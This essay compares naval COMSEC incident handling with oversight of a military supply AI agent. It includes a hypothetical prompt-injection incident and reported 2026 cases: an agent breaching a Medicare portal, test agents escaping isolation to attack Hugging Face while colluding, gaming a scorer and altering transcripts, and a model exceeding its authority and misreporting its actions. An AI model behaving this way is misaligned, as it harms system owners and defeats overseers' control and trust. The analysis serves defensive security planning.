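### An incident list for the supply agent

A useful list for the supply agent would contain only events that a person or program can check against a record. Each cause should produce one report, so a faulty update that affects all 200 copies is a single incident. The draft below uses the Navy's categories where they fit.

| Event | Nearest COMSEC category | First action | Report within |
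|---|---|---|---|
| A signing key, its hardware or its backup is missing, or somebody has copied it | Physical | Remove the key from every system's list of trusted keys | 1 hour |
| The ordering system accepts a credential that the server did not issue | Cryptographic | Stop accepting the agent's orders | 1 hour |
| Two machines use the same credential, or an unapproved copy appears | Physical | Block that identity | 1 hour |
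| A copy uses a valid credential outside its assigned task | Cryptographic | Block the copy and hold its recent orders | 1 hour |
| A copy gets into a system without a credential for it | None | Block the copy and tell that system's owner | 1 hour |
| An administrator changes the agent's permissions alone or alters the logs | Personnel | Suspend the administrator's access | 1 hour, directly to the security officer |
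| A system accepts an expired credential | Cryptographic | Correct its clock or settings | End of the watch |
| An expired credential is in a log, or nobody recorded a restart | Dangerous practice | Correct the fault | Daily summary |

The one-hour limit is much shorter than the military limits because the agent works faster. In 24 hours, one copy of the agent would use its credentials about 7,400 times.

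The fourth event is the hardest to define. Its closest precedent is the U.S. Navy's rule against using a key for anything but its intended purpose, but that rule is mainly about matching keys to equipment and kinds of traffic, so an officer who gives a foolish order over the right radio with the right key has not caused a COMSEC incident.

For the supply agent, somebody would have to write down the assigned task, including the depots each copy serves, the records it needs and the actions it may take. A copy that reads the records of a depot it doesn't serve is then acting outside its task, even if its permissions allow the access. Ordering 400 batteries instead of 40 for its own depot is normally a supply error that the depot can handle as such, but it belongs on the list if a planted instruction caused it.

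Failed attempts are a borderline case. If permissions matched the task exactly, the database would refuse every request outside it, and this incident could not occur. But a copy that keeps requesting forbidden records may be following a planted instruction, and it may eventually find a way in. The Navy counts some attempts as incidents, such as attempted unauthorised maintenance. A sensible rule for the agent would be to put a single refused request in the daily summary and report a series of them within the hour.

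### One case, hour by hour

At 10 p.m., somebody saves an instruction in the remarks of three stock records. It tells any agent that reads it to look up stock levels at other depots and copy the totals into the remarks field of its orders, where depot clerks can read them.

Copy 57 reads one of these records at 2:05 a.m. and follows the instruction. Its credential is valid, and the server keeps renewing it.

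At 3 a.m., a program that compares the database's log with each copy's assigned task finds the extra requests and calls the watch supervisor. By then, copy 57 has read about 280 records.

By 3:05, the supervisor blocks copy 57 at the database and the ordering system. She also holds the other 199 copies' orders, since any of them may have read the same text. She doesn't restart copy 57, because a restart might erase the working text that shows what it read. The U.S. Navy similarly tells units to seal equipment that somebody may have tampered with and leave it alone until NSA sends instructions.

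At 3:30, she sends the initial report to the officer who owns the ordering system, the security officer, the database owner and the depots that received the orders. It lists the copy, the times, the records and what she has done, and gives the cause as unknown.

By 4:30, a search has found the three records and shown that 11 copies read at least one of them, although only two acted on what they read. The supervisor blocks all 11 and sends an amplifying report.

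At 5 a.m., the officer lets the other 189 copies resume, with the three records removed. About 1,500 of their orders have been waiting. The broker releases those that fit the daily plan and sends the rest to a clerk. In effect, the officer has excluded 11 stations from the net and kept it running for the others.

Later that morning, the officer evaluates the incident as a compromise because clerks with no need to know the totals could have read them. Nobody stole a credential, so issuing new credentials would not help.

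The review has to cover orders placed since 10 p.m., when the text first appeared, not just those placed after the alarm went off at 3 a.m. The 11 copies placed up to 220 orders in those five hours, and checking them at five minutes each takes about 18 hours. The security officer treats the question of who planted the text as a separate personnel incident.

### The Medicare portal case

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the government was not notified until 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI said that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that its models had taken unintended actions while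 looking up answers on several Australian government sites. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports Albanese as saying that, at that stage, no personal information was believed to have been accessed.

OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing its agents' earlier work after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on the company's account and on press reports, OpenAI attributed the further delay to wanting to finish its investigation and send the agencies a detailed account. It later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In 2000, the U.S. Air Force had told units not to delay an initial report to get all the facts.

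COMSEC rules did not apply to OpenAI or the portal. If a 72-hour limit had run from OpenAI's discovery in mid-August, Australia would have heard around 18 August, about three weeks earlier than it did. The other two months of delay came before OpenAI noticed anything, so a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened them. The Australian government's systems did not detect the access, and Albanese said the investigation would look at why. The Navy's rule on audit records would not have helped either, because it allows six months between reviews.

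The notice also went to the wrong place. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* says OpenAI sent it to the public mailbox of Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. According to Bot Mutiny, staff checked that mailbox once a day and read the email on Friday 11 September. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate the following Tuesday and first asked OpenAI for details a week after that. A naval unit, by contrast, has a list of addressees for each kind of incident, and for the most urgent reports it must have somebody ready to answer questions.

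The agent reached the portal without a private account or password, so comparing the credentials issued with those used would have found nothing wrong. This is why the supply agent's list includes access without a credential. To report such an event within an hour, the watch supervisor would need a contact who answers at night for every system the agent can reach over the network, including those it has no permission to use.

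## When the authorised holder is the threat

The agent that reached the Medicare portal had no account there, but John Walker, the US Navy communications specialist who sold keys to the Soviet Union, handled keys as part of his job. Controls that keep outsiders away from a key don't stop someone like Walker, or an AI agent that misuses a credential its owner meant it to have.

### Seventeen years of copying

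In 1967, Walker had a failed restaurant business and debts he couldn't pay, according to ClearanceJobs (2022). He walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and, according to FBI Studies (2015), handed an official a sample of the top secret key lists for the KL-47 cipher machine.

The KL-47 scrambled messages with wired wheels, which operators set according to a key list. An eavesdropper needed both the wiring and the current list. According to a personal blog, Arnhemjim (2018), Walker's Soviet handlers gave him a miniature camera and a device that could read the wiring. The details are uncertain given the source, but a camera would explain why his key-material accounts still balanced, since he could copy a list without removing it.

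Major Laura Heath studied the case in a 2005 master's thesis at the US Army's staff college. According to Schneier, in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, she set out to explain why the broadcast system that carried the Navy's operational orders to ships at sea had no defence against one sailor acting alone. In the part of her abstract reproduced in Whitecaps (2005), she concludes that the Navy's audits could not detect illicit copying "even in theory". She also found that far too many people had access to the keys, that background investigations were cursory and often late, and that several organisations shared responsibility for security, which left gaps between them.

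Walker sold keys himself until he retired from the Navy in 1976, according to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*. After that he depended on other people's access. He had already recruited Jerry Whitworth, another Navy communications specialist. His brother Arthur worked for a defence contractor, and his son Michael stole secrets from the aircraft carrier Nimitz. Walker also tried to recruit his daughter, who refused. The KGB paid him about a million dollars in all.

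In more than 17 years, no inventory, audit or background check exposed Walker. His wife, Barbara, knew almost from the beginning and went with him on some of his spying trips. In November 1984, when they were estranged, she telephoned the FBI's Boston office, according to FBI Studies. The FBI arrested the ring the following May. She later said she would never have told anyone if she had known Michael was involved. Walker's handlers had warned him that she was the weak link, and USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) reports that he thought he might have continued spying if not for her.

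The damage looked worse as time passed. In June 1985, The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage* reported damage described as "serious but not catastrophic". That October, Walker pleaded guilty under an agreement to tell investigators everything he had given the Soviets. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger concluded that the Soviet Union had made significant gains in naval warfare. EagleSpeak's *Spy Tale* (2010) quotes his list of what the Soviets had learned, including weapons and sensor data and the tactics of ships, submarines and aircraft.

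Walker's keys also made captured equipment useful. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the services knew that the capture of the Pueblo had compromised the KW-7, then the most widely used US cipher machine, but new machines were very expensive.

### The rules that followed

Navy Secretary John Lehman announced the first changes within weeks of the arrests. The Navy would give fewer people access to classified material, have commanders evaluate their security officers personally, and search briefcases at random. A briefcase search might find a stolen document but could easily miss a roll of film. Reducing access would probably have helped more, because it addressed one of the weaknesses Heath later identified.

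The armed forces' two-person rule for top secret keys would have countered Walker's method more directly, but there is little public evidence that his case led to the rule. In a comment on a blog post by Schneier (2005), a former serviceman recalled that cryptographic materials required two-person control after Walker's arrest, and that this made scheduling a nightmare. His account is plausible, but he was recalling events from twenty years earlier, and it cannot establish whether the rule was new or extended an older one.

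A two-person rule would have made Walker's spying much harder, but not impossible. He did find an accomplice with access to keys, but under the rule he would have needed one in each place he worked, on the same shift. Any colleague he approached might also have reported him to the FBI.

### Screening people who hold keys

COMSEC screening is meant to exclude people like Walker before they handle a key. Each person must first hold a clearance, and the need-to-know rule then limits them to the secrets their job requires.

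National policy also requires every federal agency that uses classified cryptographic information to have a cryptographic access programme. In an Army unit, the intelligence officer runs the programme, according to the Department of the Army. The officer briefs each person and has them sign a certificate that the unit keeps on file. Participants must also accept random counterintelligence polygraph tests, which ask about matters such as espionage and not about private life. Anyone who refuses a test loses access. When the Army supports another agency's encryption, the account manager asks that agency to confirm that it follows the same policy, and reports to Army headquarters if it won't.

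It is hard to say how well this works, because there appear to be no public figures on how many spies the programme has caught or deterred. Polygraphs have a poor record as a screening tool. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two while spying for Moscow, and in 2003 the US National Research Council concluded that they were too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees.

Screening for spies is difficult partly because spies are rare. Suppose 10,000 people hold keys and ten of them are spies. A test that catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest people will flag eight spies and 999 others. The Army can't dismiss a thousand people to remove eight spies, and the other two have passed. The test may still be useful if it deters people from spying, but those people are hard to count.

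Background checks are more likely to expose a spy when there is evidence to find. Walker's debts were a warning sign in 1967, and his wife later knew he was spying. A thorough investigator might have discovered either, so Heath's finding about cursory investigations matters. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalents of an investigation are tests of its behaviour and records of how its developer trained it.

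### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents found a way onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal research model did most of this.

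The misconduct began with valid access. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company had given many agents the same credential for an internal store of software packages, so that they could install what they needed. In May, agents began using the credential to leave notes for each other in the store, which they weren't authorised to do. In June, other agents used the same credential as a first step toward administrator rights.

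After that the case looks less like Walker's, because the agents exploited flaws and used other people's credentials they found on the internet. Both cases still show how much damage can follow from access granted for a good reason. The shared credential also had the same weakness as a key shared by thirty radios, because it didn't show which agent was using it. OpenAI withdrew the credential from new work in early July.

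METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep all the agents isolated from each other.

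The agents' recorded reasoning, which Wijk and colleagues examined, shows that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. This contradicts Fortune (2026), which had suggested in July that the models might not have regarded their actions as cheating.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools to read very long transcripts, and couldn't question the model mainly responsible. OpenAI also set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information from the report. The central figures are probably sound because the investigators had the message board itself, but their explanations of the agents' behaviour are less certain.

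### Motive

Walker spied for money, but the agents' motive seems to have come from the tests. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These were 22 percent of all the tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. The agents could not succeed honestly, so they looked for another way to get a passing score.

OpenAI, the developer, says the agents in the attack were looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, since many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. In either case the agents were trying to cheat on a test, a motive no background investigator would think to look for.

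OpenAI could search its training records for the origin of this behaviour, whereas a Navy investigator has no comparable record of how a sailor's character formed. Some agents had earned rewards in training for solutions they got by cheating, and the cheating became more common as training went on.

An operator can also remove some of the motive by choosing what an agent gets credit for, whereas a commander has little control over a sailor's debts. Suppose the supply section judges its agent only by the number of shortages it resolves, and no depot has the part that a unit needs. A copy of the agent can then improve its score only by doing something it shouldn't, such as marking another unit's reserved stock as available. If the section counts "no stock available" as a satisfactory answer, the copy has less reason to do that.

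### Deterrence

The threat of prison didn't stop Walker, who received two life sentences. It would not deter the supply agent either, but the agent's behaviour might still depend on whether it expects someone to detect a violation.

The agents in the July tests did respond to the prospect of detection. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained an answer improperly. Instead of giving up, they put a great deal of effort into finding ways to alter the transcripts. Some also ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks, because the results would help other agents. Agents acting as recruiters looked for copies that had little time left or had already spoiled their own chances.

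Penalising one copy would be a weak deterrent in such a group. Checks that no copy can alter are more promising because they make cheating less likely to work. An ordering system that keeps its own record and rejects orders that break its rules doesn't rely on the agent fearing a penalty.

### Many copies, acting quickly

Walker recruited three people in 17 years, whereas the agents recruited hundreds of others in less than a day. On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and another posted instructions to the message board. Of the 533 agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as having already been on the board for some time, over 90 percent quickly joined in.

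Copies of a model don't always act alike. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board, and at least one that found the plan refused to take part because it judged the plan malicious. But agents that share a model and read the same messages are much more likely to agree than a sailor and a randomly chosen colleague, which is another reason not to have one copy check another.

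The 200 copies of the supply agent could also leave each other messages. They all read the same stock records, so a remarks field could serve as a message board as easily as a store of software packages did. The database could reject free text from the agent, or store it where other copies can't read it.

The agents also needed little time. Their main message board began on 8 July, and Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. A random polygraph once a year might catch somebody who photographs a key list every month, but it comes too late for an attack that lasts five days.

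Removing one copy may not end the problem either. On 19 July, agents based on another internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make new administrator credentials, whereas Walker had to photograph each new key list.

### Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

Testing an agent has some advantages over investigating a sailor, partly because the agent can be copied. A tester can give a thousand copies of the supply agent a credential with too many permissions and see how many misuse it.

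The results depend heavily on the test conditions. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task during the same kind of evaluation. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers use. OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary.

This is good news for anyone who uses the model exactly as OpenAI sells it, but it also means that a small change of setting can greatly alter the agent's behaviour. A good result in one setting is therefore weak evidence about another. The supply agent would run on a military network with its own instructions, tools and data, so a certificate based on tests of a commercial coding assistant would be of little use in predicting its behaviour.

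A large reduction may also leave too many failures. If the agent would misuse its access in one order in 100 without the extra instructions, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 10,000, or about two a day at 19,200 orders a day.

### Testing in place of a clearance

GPT-6.1 Astra is a strong recent example of why models should be tested before deployment. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes went beyond its authorised work without checking back, and in some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI found these faults before customers gave the model access to their systems, just as a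 clearance investigation is supposed to find problems before a person is given access.

The case also shows how quickly a test result can become outdated. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. Jain said it was difficult to train an agent both to push through obstacles and to stop at the edge of its authority. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the same tendency that leads an agent to exceed its permissions. An office that had approved the earlier model would have been wrong to extend that approval to the new one, so each update to the supply agent's model should count as a new applicant.

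Someone also has to decide how much testing is enough. When a test finds no failures, statisticians often estimate the highest plausible failure rate by dividing three by the number of trials. After 3,000 orders without a violation, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000, or 19 violations a day. To be reasonably confident of fewer than one a day, the testers would need about 58,000 orders without a violation. The 200 copies could process that many in a simulation in three days, so the amount of testing isn't the main obstacle.

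Realism is harder to achieve. The calculation assumes that the simulated orders, including the planted instructions that an enemy would write, resemble real ones, and that the agent behaves the same way when it can tell it is in a test. The agents in July spent much of their effort working out how a scorer would judge them, and an agent that recognises a test might pass by doing what the testers hope to see.

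Another weakness is that OpenAI tested its own model and decided what counted as a pass. It deserves some credit for a decision that presumably cost it money, and The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls such a decision rare for a major developer. But the same article says that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations that the original report did not name, so outsiders can't judge how serious the failures were. Armed forces don't let sailors conduct their own clearance investigations. For the same reason, they would need to test the supply agent themselves, on a copy of the network where it will work.

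### Monitoring in place of a polygraph

Continuous monitoring would cover the conduct that tests fail to predict. It suits AI agents better than people, because a program can check an agent's every action and often its written reasoning. OpenAI says the models in the break-in reasoned very explicitly about attempts to deceive the scorer. Polygraph examiners don't have such direct evidence. The company also says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

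OpenAI made that claim when it already knew what to look for. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the company's safeguards. Monitoring raised alarms at the time, but the larger problem was the response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several of those alarms.

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the unauthorised message board and others reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the tests but advised that the tests didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the package store had failed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders shut it down and fixed several faults, but the tests resumed on 7 July. The message board that led to the attack began the next day.

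OpenAI's new rules try to correct this. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. If staff called out for a serious alert can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. As with the COMSEC presumption that a missing key is compromised, uncertainty becomes a reason to act. In the hour this could take, the 200 copies of the supply agent could place 800 orders, so the broker would need to hold unusual ones during that time.

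Monitoring also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered what some of their commands appeared to do in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The changes they found were small trials, but a more skilful change would have been harder to notice. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. The two statements may refer to different records. For the supply agent, it is safer to judge each copy by the logs of the stock database and the ordering system, which the agent cannot edit, and to check its own account of its work.

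Another incident followed in September, despite the improved controls. According to Digital Trends, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions, but this time staff stopped the training run and the company paused similar work.

When monitoring finds misconduct, someone has to learn what caused it, since the other copies may have the same fault. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. Walker's plea agreement served a similar purpose by requiring him to explain what he had sold. An agent's explanation is less reliable than a full set of transcripts, so the supply section should keep the working text of any copy it blocks, along with the exact version of the model, until investigators have finished with both.
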